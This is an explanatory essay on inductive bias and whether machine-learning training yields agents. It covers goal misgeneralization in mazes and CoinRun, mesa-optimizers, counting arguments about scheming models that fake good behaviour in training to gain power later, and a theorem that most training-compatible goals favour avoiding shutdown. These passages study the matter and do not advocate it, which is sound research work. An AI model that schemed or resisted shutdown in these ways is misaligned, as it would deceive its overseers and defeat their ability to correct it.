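# Inductive biases and agency in machine learning: why training produces agents or does not, and how to study it

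## What inductive bias is and what counts as an agent

In machine learning, an inductive bias is anything other than the training data that influences which solution a learning algorithm finds. Many different programs fit the same training data equally well, so every learning algorithm must have some inductive bias to arrive at one of them. Some of these programs are agents, meaning that they contain a goal and work out which actions lead to it. Others produce the same actions during training without working them out from a goal. When both kinds fit the data, inductive bias determines which kind training produces. This matters to AI safety researchers because an agent with an unintended goal can keep pursuing it competently in untested situations.

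### How a network learns

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers in it, its parameters or weights. At the start these are usually random and the outputs are useless. To train the network, engineers choose a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs on the training examples fall from the desired ones. An algorithm then works out in which direction a small change to the weights would raise the loss fastest (the gradient) and takes a small step the opposite way. With θ for the weights, L for the loss and η for the size of the step:

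θ_new = θ_old − η∇L(θ_old)

Gradient descent is this step, repeated thousands or millions of times. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) stresses that the rule is local, meaning that each step uses only information from around the current weights. The process is not guaranteed to reach the best setting of the weights, and two runs that start from different weights or take their steps differently can end at different settings with equally low loss.

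In reinforcement learning, the system acts in an environment, such as a video game or a maze, and receives a numerical reward instead of being shown the desired outputs. Training then adjusts the weights to make the more rewarding actions more likely. The result is a policy, a rule that maps what the system has observed to what it does. *Lifeworld Analysis*, a paper on how agents fit their surroundings, points out that a policy specifies the action for each state but not the process that produces it.

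A good score in training does not guarantee a good score off-distribution, that is, on inputs unlike those seen in training. Even models trained on the same data can differ widely on such inputs. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained the language model BERT further a hundred separate times on the same examples of one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. On new examples similar to those in training, the hundred copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. They were also tested on pairs with subject and object swapped. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On these pairs, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

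### Why no learner can do without bias

Suppose the training data are three points, (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), and the learner must predict the value at x = 4. The line y = x fits perfectly and gives 4. But every curve of the form

y = x + c(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

fits perfectly too, because the added term is zero at all three points. At x = 4 such a curve gives 4 + 6c, which is 10 for c = 1 and −2 for c = −1. Nothing in the data favours one value of c over another. A learner that answers 4 does so because of something besides the data.

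Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Inductive Bias* uses an example to show how much a learner's predictions depend on its starting assumptions. An urn holds ten balls, each red or white, and the first three drawn are red. A learner that assumes the urn started with five red and five white balls puts the chance of a fourth red at 2/7. A second learner assumes that somebody picked a proportion of red at random and filled the urn accordingly, and it puts the chance at 4/5. Both gave 1/2 before the first draw, so the same evidence moved them in opposite directions. A third learner assumes that each ball independently had a 1/4 chance of being red. Its estimate stays at 1/4 whatever is drawn, because under its assumptions one ball carries no information about the next.

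The no-free-lunch theorems generalise the point. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, restate a result of David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer that every learner has 50% accuracy on unseen examples when averaged over all possible ways of sorting inputs into two classes. Of all the labellings that agree with the training data, exactly half put any given unseen input in one class and half in the other, so any guess is right half the time. This average counts every labelling equally, and nearly all labellings are patternless. For a random string of bits, the chance that some program at least 20 bits shorter than the string reproduces it is at most 2⁻¹⁹, about one in half a million. Real datasets, by contrast, compress a great deal, so a learner biased towards simple patterns can beat chance on the problems that come up in practice, while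 doing worse on problems that hardly ever arise.

An inductive bias can favor some solutions without ruling out others. Wilson (2024), in *How do we build a general intelligence?*, separates the solutions a learner can represent from those it is likely to find, and uses "inductive bias" only for the latter. A learner restricted to straight lines could never return the wiggly curves above, whereas one with what *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) calls a soft inductive bias could return any of them but would normally return the line. Large neural networks are closer to the second case. They can represent an enormous range of functions, including agents and non-agents, so it is more useful to ask which functions training tends to reach than which ones the networks could compute.

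### Where the bias comes from

*Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) follows a standard textbook by Tom Mitchell in defining inductive bias as the factors, other than the data, that influence what a model learns. The most familiar factor is architecture, the wiring of the network. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in an image, so a pattern learned in one corner carries over to the others. Such networks learn to classify images from less data than plain layered networks, which have separate weights for each position.

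Initial weights can matter as much. Bencomo and colleagues trained 430 models of four architectures, using an outer training loop that tuned the starting weights and step sizes over many related tasks. In one task, a network had to infer a rule, such as "red and not square", from five labelled objects. With random starting weights, accuracy after 200 steps ranged from 63.5% to 73.4%, depending on the architecture and on whether the objects were given as pictures or bits. With tuned starting weights, every variant reached between 82.3% and 85.8% after a single step. Much of what looks like an architecture's bias can therefore come from its starting weights. However, all four architectures failed badly on tasks far from those in the outer loop.

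The optimizer, the rule for turning gradients into steps, is another source of inductive bias. Pascanu and colleagues trained small networks on three scrambled versions of a set of handwritten digits, one after another, using three different optimizers. Shampoo, an optimizer that accounts for how weights interact, produced more compact internal representations than the other two from the same starting weights, and its networks forgot less of the earlier versions. Pascanu and colleagues present this small demonstration as something close to a thought experiment. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) reports a similar effect in noisy financial data, where different optimizers reached statistically indistinguishable test losses but learned different functions.

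Regularization adds a term to the loss that penalises something other than error, typically large weights. In the example of the three points, a penalty on the size of c would push the learner to the straight line. Training can also keep weights small without such a term. A large network has many settings with low loss, so gradient descent from small initial weights is likely to reach one nearby, where the weights are still small. Pascanu and colleagues point out that an algorithm that took large steps would lose this effect.

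The last factor is the order in which examples arrive. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the hundred copies of BERT differed only in the random starting weights of their last layer and in how examples were randomly grouped into batches. Together these two differences were enough to produce the spread among the copies, but the experiment does not show how much each contributed.

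In this sense of the term, inductive bias favors some policies over others among those that fit the training data and reward. The choice of data or reward is not itself an inductive bias, because it changes which policies fit, as scattering the cheese around a maze during training or rewarding something else would. Usage varies somewhat, and Bencomo and colleagues also count the data format and the measure of error as possible sources of bias. But without some such distinction, we cannot ask the question this subject is about, which is what decides between solutions that fit the data equally well.

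### Two policies in one maze

One example is a maze on a four-by-four grid. In training, a character always starts in the bottom-left corner, the walls never change, and a piece of cheese is always in the top-right corner. Reaching the cheese brings reward. The only shortest route is up, up, right, up, right, right.

One policy stores those six moves and plays them back in order, whatever is on the screen. Another plans a route by reading the positions of the walls and the cheese from the screen and numbering each reachable square by how many steps it is from the cheese. It then repeatedly moves to a neighbouring square with a lower number. In training, both policies make the same six moves and collect the same reward, so no score computed from training runs can distinguish them.

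If we move the cheese to the top-left corner, the stored list still produces the same six moves, which lead to an empty corner, while the planner renumbers the squares and walks to the cheese.

That test can't distinguish the stored list from a policy that plans a route to the top-right corner regardless of what lies there, because both end in the same empty corner. Changing the walls or the starting square would distinguish them, because the planner would still reach the corner while the stored list would run into a wall. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks on randomly generated mazes with the cheese always in the top-right corner. When they placed the cheese elsewhere, the networks ignored it and navigated to the corner. The mazes were all different, so a fixed list of moves could not have done this. Real networks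 also need not fit any of these cases exactly. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) reports that one of these networks went to the corner in some mazes and to the cheese in others.

Psychologists met the same problem with rats long before anyone trained a network in a maze. Goodman (2021), in *Place vs. Response Learning*, reviews experiments with a plus-shaped maze in which the rat always starts from, say, the north arm and always finds food in the west arm. It may have learned a turn, or it may have learned a place, and during training the behaviour looks the same. The experimenter then starts the rat from the south arm. A rat that makes its old turn ends up in the east arm, and a rat that learned the place goes west. After years of dispute over which kind of learning was the natural one, researchers concluded that either could dominate, depending on such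 things as the amount of training and the visual surroundings. In one experiment that *A general model of hippocampal and dorsal striatal learning and decision making* analyses, untreated rats shifted towards the stored turn as training went on. The task stayed the same and the solution changed. (Going to a learned place is weaker evidence of planning than the grid example assumes; a rat may simply approach a landmark.)

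### Behaviour and structure

All these tests assess a system from outside and detect agent-like behaviour, which means reliably steering many different situations towards the same kind of outcome. Agent-like structure instead means having internal parts that work as a world model, a goal, and a process that uses both to choose actions. The grid planner has both the behaviour and the structure, and the stored list has neither.

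Two systems can behave identically but choose their actions in different ways. The online essay *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* quotes a comparison by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah between two tic-tac-toe players. One works through the possible continuations of the game and picks the move with the best guaranteed result. The other looks up its move in a giant table that covers every position. They play identically, and changing the position can't reveal the difference because the table has no gaps. The stored list in the maze was detectable only because it was so short.

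A strict lookup table is a policy that stores one answer for every possible input history and computes nothing else. With ten possible observations at each step, a table covering twenty-step histories needs 10²⁰ entries. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) argues on such grounds that a table is infeasible in any complex setting, and that a system that relies on memorised cases can only interpolate naively when given an unfamiliar input or a new goal. Nobody expects training to produce a complete lookup table for a rich environment. The table is useful as a logical counterexample, because it proves that two systems can behave identically without having the same structure.

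Less extreme cases are harder to classify. A commenter on the same essay mentions the rule of keeping one's right hand on the wall, which leads out of any maze whose walls are all connected. A program that follows this rule reaches the exit from many starting points in many mazes, which is agent-like behaviour by most standards, but it has no map and compares no routes. Shah thinks that goal-directedness, meaning how well one can predict what a system does by assuming it has a goal, lies on a continuous spectrum. Several formal measures of it exist. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* is about the conditions under which agent-like behaviour implies agent-like structure.

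The best-known term for a structure of this kind is "mesa-optimizer". *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside it. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches through weights for a low loss. If the network it produces is also an optimizer, that network is a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" was coined as the opposite of "meta"). The term refers to the whole trained model, not to a smaller agent inside it.

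The definition classifies a system by the algorithm it runs, not by its effects. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it doesn't search for anything; the person who designed it did the searching. For the same reason, a model that learns a separate output for every input cannot be a mesa-optimizer, however well it performs, whereas the grid planner is one. The definition is harder to apply to an actual network because, as Hubinger and colleagues concede, no general and precise definition of "optimizer" exists and researchers can see only a little of what goes on inside a network.

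Training seems to produce both networks that memorise actions and networks that plan. According to Langosco and colleagues, reinforcement learning in environments with little variety tends to yield memorised sequences of actions. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found internal planning in a network trained on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, although nobody had built a planning procedure into it. Variety in the training environment presumably explains part of this difference, but it cannot explain all of it. Hubinger and colleagues point out that even a single maze, if long and winding enough, takes more bits to store turn by turn than a general path-finding program does, so a strong bias towards short programs could produce a planner even when a list of turns would have earned the same reward. This leaves open which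 policy training will produce, and why, when several fit the training data equally well.

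## Why training data and reward leave agency undecided

The argument that inductive bias decides whether training produces an agent has four steps:

1. Training constrains what a system does only on the inputs that it covers.
2. The solutions that meet those constraints include both agents and non-agents.
3. The learning algorithm returns one of these solutions.
4. Whatever makes it return that solution rather than another, in other words its inductive bias, therefore decides whether the result is an agent.

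The conclusion follows almost directly from the definition of inductive bias, so the argument gives no reason to think either agents or non-agents are more likely. One of its earlier steps could still be wrong.

### How much training leaves open

The loss depends only on what a network does with its training inputs, so an enormous number of functions fit the training data equally well. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) discusses a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million pairs of such numbers and 19,999 possible answers, so the number of ways to assign an answer to every pair has about 430 million digits. Requiring the right answer on all 992 examples shortens that number by only about 4,270 digits. Almost all the remaining functions get most other sums wrong. The network generalised anyway, so something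 besides the data strongly influenced which function it learned.

Perhaps real networks simply can't represent the bad functions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues, whose experiment Belrose and Pope describe, tested this by adding a term to the loss that rewarded a network for doing badly on a separate set of examples. The resulting networks were almost perfect on the training data and scored below 53% on new inputs, where guessing gives 50%. Ordinary training gave 98.5%. The bad networks usually had weights close to those of the good ones. (The extra term gave the algorithm information that the training set lacks, so the experiment shows that such solutions exist, not that ordinary training would find them.)

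Even training on every possible input would settle only a system's behaviour and not its structure, as the two tic-tac-toe players show.

### Whether agents and non-agents both fit

In the fixed maze, training data and reward leave agency undecided because the stored list and the planner earn the same reward. This is less clear for harder tasks. No network has room for a complete lookup table, and some researchers argue that hard enough tasks force agent-like structure on anything that does well at them. If they are right about a task, only agents fit it, so inductive bias can't affect whether training produces an agent, though it may still affect which goal the agent has. The limit on network size complicates this, because architecture is itself a source of inductive bias. If a table fits the data but is too large for the network, the architecture excludes it.

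Treating models as exactly tied on training data or reward is also an idealisation. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good motives during training to gain power later, Joe Carlsmith notes that training can select a model that fits the data slightly worse if the inductive biases favour it enough, much as scientists sometimes prefer a simpler theory that fits a little worse. But if agents earn slightly more reward than non-agents, that difference may mostly determine which kind of model training produces. Carlsmith compares training to a house buyer who searches hard for the lowest price but also has other criteria that nobody understands well. He would look at price first to predict which house the buyer picks.

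This matters most where one kind of solution performs better, and less once training has reached a near-perfect score, because many solutions then share that score. Carlsmith mentions an effect that may be an example of bias in this situation. A network's error on the training set sometimes falls to zero while its error on new inputs is still high, and further training then lowers the error on new inputs. The fit to the training data was already perfect, so something else must have caused the later improvement, possibly biases that needed more time to act.

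### Whether broad data would settle the matter

One could object that a varied enough training set leaves little for bias to decide. Belrose and Pope similarly argue that training only has to produce systems that behave well in the scenarios they are likely to encounter. They cite John Miller and colleagues, who found that good performance in training usually carries over to test sets that look fairly different. The hundred copies of BERT are a counterexample, because they diverged on sentences with subject and object swapped.

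The video game CoinRun, in which the player runs through a level to reach a coin, gives the objection more support. Networks trained with the coin always at the far end learned to run to the end, and ignored the coin when it was somewhere else. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay points out that putting the coin in random places in a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed the problem.

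So a small change in the data changed the outcome. But the same commenter adds that astronomically many strange rules also fit the randomised episodes and fail in other levels, and the networks learned none of them. The new episodes ruled out "run to the end", and inductive bias then favoured "get the coin" over the other rules that still fitted.

Broad training data also cannot rule out a model that recognises when it is in training and behaves well for that reason. Such a model would fit any training set, because giving the right answers during training serves whatever goal it has. Networks trained on CoinRun are far too simple to do this, so their response to better data is weak evidence about systems that could.

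### The claim as a formula

Let the prior weight of a solution be the probability that the algorithm would return it if no data had ruled anything out. If the data remove the solutions that don't fit and leave the relative weights of the others unchanged, then

P(agent | data) = (total prior weight of the agents that fit) / (total prior weight of all solutions that fit)

This is Bayes' rule for the case where each solution either fits the data or doesn't. To allow for imperfect fits, we can multiply each weight by a factor that shrinks as the training loss grows.

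Suppose that 1,000 solutions fit and 900 of them are agents. If all have the same weight, the probability of an agent is 90%. Now let each of the 100 non-agents have 100 times the weight of an agent. The agents have a total weight of 900 and the non-agents 10,000, so the probability is

900 / (900 + 10,000) ≈ 8%

Written as odds, the formula separates the number of solutions from their weights:

odds of an agent = (number of agents / number of non-agents) × (average weight of an agent / average weight of a non-agent)

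In the example, the odds of getting an agent are 9 × 1/100 = 0.09, which is a probability of about 8%. A large majority of agents among the fitting solutions makes an agent likely only if the solutions' weights don't cancel that majority.

We can also hold the biases fixed and add data. Suppose 90 of the 100 non-agents fail on some new training examples and every agent passes. The remaining non-agents have a total weight of 1,000, so the probability of an agent rises from 8% to 900/1,900, or about 47%. It is therefore too strong to say that biases "determine" whether training produces an agent, if that means they alone decide it. The data determine which solutions are left, and the biases determine how probability is divided among them.

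In practice, training data and inductive bias are harder to separate than the formula suggests. Each step of gradient descent depends on training examples, so the data determines which solutions fit and may also affect which of those training is likely to reach. In reinforcement learning, bias also affects the data, because a system's actions determine which states it visits. A bias towards certain actions early in training therefore changes the data the system later learns from.

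### Counting arguments

A counting argument infers that an outcome is likely because it could come about in many ways. The best-known example in AI safety is about schemers. *Scheming AIs* defines a schemer as a model that understands how its training works and performs well in it in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs.

Suppose training rewards a model for collecting gold coins within an episode, which is one run of the task. A model that wants what training rewards can only want gold coins in that episode, and a model that wants the reward itself can only want the reward. A schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness over all of time, because any of these goals could give it a reason to collect the coins for now. More possible schemers than non-schemers would therefore earn high reward so, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

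All these candidates have goals, so the argument assumes that training produces an agent and concerns only which kind. But the inference is the same as going from 900 solutions in 1,000 to a probability of 90%. It gives the ratio of the counts and assumes that the ratio of average weights is close to one.

Carlsmith sets out this version, which he calls the strict counting argument, but does not rely on it. He doubts that gradient descent is equally likely to select each individual model. Similarly, if an area has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, that ratio is weak evidence of where Bob will eat, because he may prefer Mexican food.

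He also imagines that there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal, a ratio he says is invented. If each step of gradient descent can halve the set of candidate goals, 100 steps are enough to overcome this ratio, and he understands that a very large training run may take more than a million. But the steps help only if something in the reward or the biases favours the non-schemer, and we can't determine whether anything does by counting goals.

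Carlsmith finds a "hazy" counting argument more persuasive. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still earn high reward, so without a good account of why training would avoid all of them, the possibility of scheming deserves substantial weight. He admits that the argument is informal and unprincipled.

Belrose and Pope answer with a parody, an argument of the same form that wrongly predicts that networks will overfit, meaning that they fit the training examples and fail on others. A network must compute a fairly specific function to do well on new inputs, but a network that merely fits the training set can do almost anything on new inputs. The parody concludes that we should expect overfitting because there are more ways to do badly than to do well. The same reasoning implies that larger networks, which can represent more functions, should generalise worse, but wider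 networks usually generalise better. Belrose and Pope say that the hazy version fails in the same way, since there also seem to be many ways to overfit. They blame both errors on the principle of indifference, which assigns every possible outcome the same probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. They put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

The parody is a good objection to any argument that gives every function the same weight, but it gives much less support to a figure of 0.1%. Success on new examples is evidence that training favours functions that generalise. A schemer would also answer those examples correctly, however, so this success cannot show that training is biased against schemers. Belrose and Pope offer other reasons to think that it is. Carlsmith replied that such reasons are worth arguing for directly, since evidence about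 the biases of gradient descent could outweigh a counting argument made without knowing those biases.

Commenters on the essay, including Evan Hubinger, first author of the paper that defined mesa-optimizers, objected that the parody counts functions when it should count the programs or weight settings that compute them. A simpler function leaves more of a program's bits free to vary, so more programs compute it.

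Suppose that every program is exactly 20 bits long and that a straight line passes through all the training points. A program for the line needs 5 bits and ignores the other 15, so 2¹⁵, or 32,768, programs compute it. Storing the points one by one takes 12 bits, and the remaining 8 set what the program does on other inputs. That gives 2⁸, or 256, programs, each computing a different function. The functions that memorise the points therefore outnumber the line by 256 to 1, but 128 times as many programs compute the line as memorise the points.

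Counting programs therefore avoids the false prediction about overfitting, but it may still favour schemers. One commenter imagines a short program that takes its goal from whatever bits are left over. Almost every goal it could pick up this way would be bad. Another commenter asks what the counting contributes once simplicity sets the weights. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 throws, almost every possible value for its chance of heads is wrong, yet we can be confident that the true value is close to 0.6. I think this is right, and that in the formula too the number of solutions matters only through their total weight.

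Choosing what to count is itself a problem, which *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates with Bertrand's paradox. If we draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and then draw a random chord (a straight line between two points on the circle), the probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how we choose the chord. If we choose its two endpoints at random, the probability is 1/3. If we choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, it is 1/2. If we choose the chord's midpoint at random within the circle, it is 1/4. Each method spreads probability evenly over a different set of possibilities, and calling the chord "random" doesn't determine which set to use.

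A commenter replied that friendly goals would occupy a tiny share of almost any space of goals unless somebody had built the space to favour them. The essay's author answered that only a vanishing fraction of the possible sets of DNA for an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet it is not that hard to set up a selection process that reliably produces legs. The author still treats such counts as some evidence, but gives them less weight the further they are from how developers actually train these systems.

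### The training-compatible goal set

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) turn this kind of reasoning into a theorem. They divide the states of an environment into those the agent visited in training and those it did not. They define a goal as a list of rewards, one for each state. The training-compatible goal set contains every goal under which the trained agent's action in each visited state is the best one available.

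In CoinRun, the coin is at the end of the level in every state visited during training. The set of goals compatible with training therefore includes both reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level. The rewards a goal assigns to unvisited states don't affect whether it belongs to the set.

The theorem concerns an agent in a new state, from which it can either shut down or do something else. Shutting down leads to a final state that it enters only once. Other actions lead to states that it can return to again and again. The proof goes as follows:

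- Take any compatible goal for which shutting down is best. If the agent gives enough weight to future rewards, the shutdown state must have a higher reward than any state it could keep revisiting.
- Swap the reward of the shutdown state with that of one revisitable state. The agent now does better to stay on and collect the higher reward repeatedly.
- Neither state appeared in training, so the new goal is also in the training-compatible set.
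- With n revisitable states there are n such swaps, so at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown.

With nine revisitable states, that is 90% of the goals. Krakovna and Kramar get from this share to a 90% chance that a trained agent avoids shutdown by assuming that the agent learns a goal and that training draws this goal uniformly at random from the compatible set. They list both assumptions as simplifications, along with conditions on the environment, such as a finite number of states and no route from the new state back to any state visited in training. The two assumptions about the goal are claims about inductive bias.

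Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal, meaning that it has internal representations of outcomes it favours and disfavours. A CoinRun network might instead run right and jump whenever an obstacle is near, without representing any outcome. If this policy earns full reward in training, it fits the data as well as a coin-seeker does. Assuming that training produces a goal gives every such policy a weight of zero, which sets the probability that training produces an agent to one before the theorem is applied.

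Belrose and Pope reject this assumption. They expect networks to learn many heuristics that are active in different situations, which people may later summarise as a goal. They argue that even an explicit objective need not describe what a system does. Their example is a hospital planner that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. If it has enough plans to choose from, it might tell staff to clean the operating room forever and never operate, because that plan exploits a flaw in the classifier. The example shows that a system that searches internally can fail to pursue its objective sensibly, but not that trained networks usually fail this way.

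The uniform draw gives every compatible goal the same weight. If each goal that favours shutdown had 100 times the weight of each goal that doesn't, the 90% would fall to about 8%, as in the earlier example. The CoinRun networks trained with a few randomly placed coins are also evidence against equal weights, since they learned the intended behaviour rather than any of the many odd alternatives.

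Bertrand's problem applies here too, because the result depends on how we divide the environment into states. If we redescribe the same environment by splitting each of the nine revisitable states in two and leaving the shutdown state whole, the guaranteed fraction rises from 9/10 to 18/19, although the network and its training haven't changed.

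## How agency can be defined and measured

To say that training is biased towards agents, we need a way to tell agents from non-agents. Researchers have proposed several, most of which are based only on behaviour and give a score rather than a yes or no. Three useful test cases are a thermostat, which turns a heater on when the room is colder than a set temperature and off otherwise; a planner, like the one in the maze; and a lookup table that reproduces the planner's behaviour exactly.

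### The intentional stance

Many of these proposals start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished several ways of predicting what a system will do. In the physical stance, we use the system's physical makeup and the laws of physics. In the intentional stance, we treat the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predict that it will act to serve those desires. On Dennett's view, we are justified in attributing a goal to a system to the extent that doing so helps us predict it.

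*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares mechanical and intentional descriptions of some example systems. Saying that a falling stone "wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, so physics describes it better. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple descriptions. The intentional stance fits the policy network of the go program AlphaGo well, even though the network can play at a high level without searching through future moves. A mechanical description of the network would be a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win at go" is short.

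The intentional stance applies equally well to the planner and the lookup table because it concerns only what they do, so it can test for agent-like behaviour but not for agent-like structure.

### Agents against devices

Orseau and colleagues turn the choice of stance into a calculation. An observer starts with even odds that a system is an agent, which pursues a goal, or a device, which responds to its inputs by a fixed rule. The observer then updates on the system's actions:

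P(agent | actions) = P(actions | agent) / [P(actions | agent) + P(actions | device)]

Each probability on the right is an average over many possible agents or devices. In the experiments, a triangle moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each possible agent headed for one of the balloons, with occasional random errors. Each possible device followed a rule that set its next move based on its last move and the kind of cell in front of it. There are roughly 10¹⁴ such rules.

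A triangle that ran in circles for 25 steps was classified as a device, at odds of more than 200 million to one, and one that went straight to a balloon was classified as an agent, at about 940 to one. Even a triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away was classified as an agent, because its route was hard to produce with a simple rule. A triangle that headed for one balloon and then changed course for a second was classified as an agent only if the model allowed agents to switch goals.

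These results depend on which devices the observer considers. Suppose the observer admits every computable device and gives one with a description of ℓ bits a weight of 2^−ℓ. For any agent, one such device is a program that contains a general planner and the agent's goal. The "device" explanation is therefore longer than the "agent" explanation by at most the length of the planner, so evidence for agency can't grow beyond a fixed limit, however long the observer watches. The observer can avoid this by also penalising devices for the time they take to compute. But this scheme doesn't penalise agents for the time they spend planning, so almost everything may look like an agent, and Orseau and colleagues suggest a handicap on agents to compensate.

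### Description length

The AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy compares the lengths of programs directly. As Xu and Rivera restate it in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024), her measure of a policy π is

g(π) = max over goals u of [(length of the shortest policy that does at least as well as π at u) − (length of u)]

The lengths are in bits. The full definition also maximises over the machine that runs the programs. If a go player's goal takes 100 bits to write down and every policy that wins as often takes at least 5,000, the player scores at least 4,900.

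A thermostat scores close to zero because its rule is about as short as its goal. A policy that acts at random also scores close to zero, even though its description may be very long, because short policies do just as well at any simple goal, and a goal that singles out this particular policy takes about as many bits to describe as the policy itself. The lookup table scores the same as the planner because the formula depends on the length of the shortest policy that does as well, not on the size of the table.

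The measure is of little direct use on real networks because computing it requires finding the shortest program for a behaviour, and no algorithm can do that in general.

### Whether a system would adapt

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) raise two objections to Orseau's approach. If a system makes only one choice between two options, every policy is too short to compress. And because the method considers only what a system actually does, it may count a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe as an agent that wants to block it. They propose that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. This excludes the rock, which wouldn't adapt if we widened the pipe.

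The main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses left or right, but ice sends it the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 if it chooses right, and 0.30 if it chooses left. An experimenter then lowers the chance of cheese on the right to 0.1, which swaps these two probabilities, and lets the mouse learn about the change over repeated trials. A mouse that wants cheese starts choosing left.

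Further interventions can distinguish what the mouse wants for its own sake from what it uses as a means. If its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse stops adapting to changes in the ice, so it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. Kenton and colleagues give an algorithm that runs such interventions on all the variables in a causal model and labels some as decisions and others as goals. They prove the labels correct under strong assumptions, including that every agent responds optimally to every intervention.

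Kenton and colleagues count a system as an agent if it would adapt its behaviour if its actions had different effects. A thermostat fails this test because it would carry on as before if somebody rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat together with its design process passes, because the designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. In reinforcement learning, the training process is an agent, but the policy it produces generally isn't, because its weights no longer change. A planner with a fixed model of what its actions do would also fail. A planner that could notice that its actions had different effects and revise its model would pass, and so would a lookup table that copied it, because the table has an entry for every history of observations, including those that reveal the change.

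This makes the test awkward for studying inductive bias. Researchers who study inductive bias want to know which finished policy training returns, but on this account the training process is an agent whatever policy it returns. The test becomes informative if we restrict it to changes that the finished policy could detect while running.

In a post for the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues treat adaptation as a matter of degree and as only one part of agency. Their other dimensions include how many options a system has and how consistently it pursues one goal. They rank a human above a fish and a fish above a thermostat, but no single ranking covers every case, since AlphaGo is more consistent than a human but has far fewer options.

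### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) object in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* that the causal test can give different answers for what is essentially the same system. For a mouse that can tell where the cheese is, the algorithm finds no agent if we model the system with ordinary variables, but finds one if we relabel some of those variables as mechanisms. Their alternative, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), doesn't need these labels and gives a score.

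MEG measures how much better we can predict a policy's actions by assuming that it pursues a goal than by guessing at random. A utility function U, which assigns a number to every outcome, represents the goal. The assumption that a policy pursues U has to yield definite predictions without requiring perfect play. So for each average utility that some policy could attain, MacDermott and colleagues take the policy that attains it and is otherwise as random as possible. This gives a family of model policies, which runs from the worst possible at U, through purely random, to the best. The score is that of whichever member predicts the real policy π best:

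MEG_U(π) = max over model policies m of E_π[Σ (log m(action) − log(1/n))]

The sum covers all the decisions, n is the number of actions available at each, and E_π is an average over the situations and actions that π produces. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one bit is 0.69 nats.

**A choice between two actions.** Suppose a mouse can smell which side the cheese is on and can go towards it or away from it. Reaching the cheese has utility +1 and missing it −1. The model policies then go towards the cheese with probability

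p = e^β / (e^β + e^−β)

where β measures how reliably the model pursues the cheese. It is zero for random choice, infinite for perfect pursuit and negative for avoidance. If the real mouse goes to the cheese 90% of the time, a model with probability p scores

0.9 ln p + 0.1 ln(1 − p) + ln 2

This comes to 0 for p = 0.5, 0.33 for p = 0.8, 0.37 for p = 0.9 and 0.22 for p = 0.99. The best model matches the mouse, with p = 0.9 and β = ln 3 ≈ 1.10, so the mouse's MEG is 0.693 − 0.325 ≈ 0.37 nats. For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, the best model has p = 1 and the score is ln 1 + ln 2 ≈ 0.69, which agrees with the figure in the paper. MacDermott and colleagues also calculate the score for a mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time, which is 0.19.

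We can read these numbers as measures of evidence. Each decision by the 90% mouse multiplies the odds of "pursues cheese" against "acts at random" by a geometric average of e^0.37, or about 1.44. After twenty decisions, the odds have typically grown about 1,600-fold.

**The algorithm.** With many decisions in a row, the method for a known utility function is to adjust β step by step:

1. Start with some value of β.
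2. Work backwards from the last decision to find the value of each action, assuming that the model will also choose its later actions with this β.
3. Let the model choose each action with probability proportional to e^(β × value).
4. Raise β if the real policy earns more utility on average than the model, lower it if it earns less, and repeat from step 2.

For the 90% mouse, the average utility is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A model with β = 0 has an average utility of 0, so β rises until the model's average is also 0.8, at β = ln 3. The score is a concave function of β, so the search can't get stuck at a local maximum below the global one.

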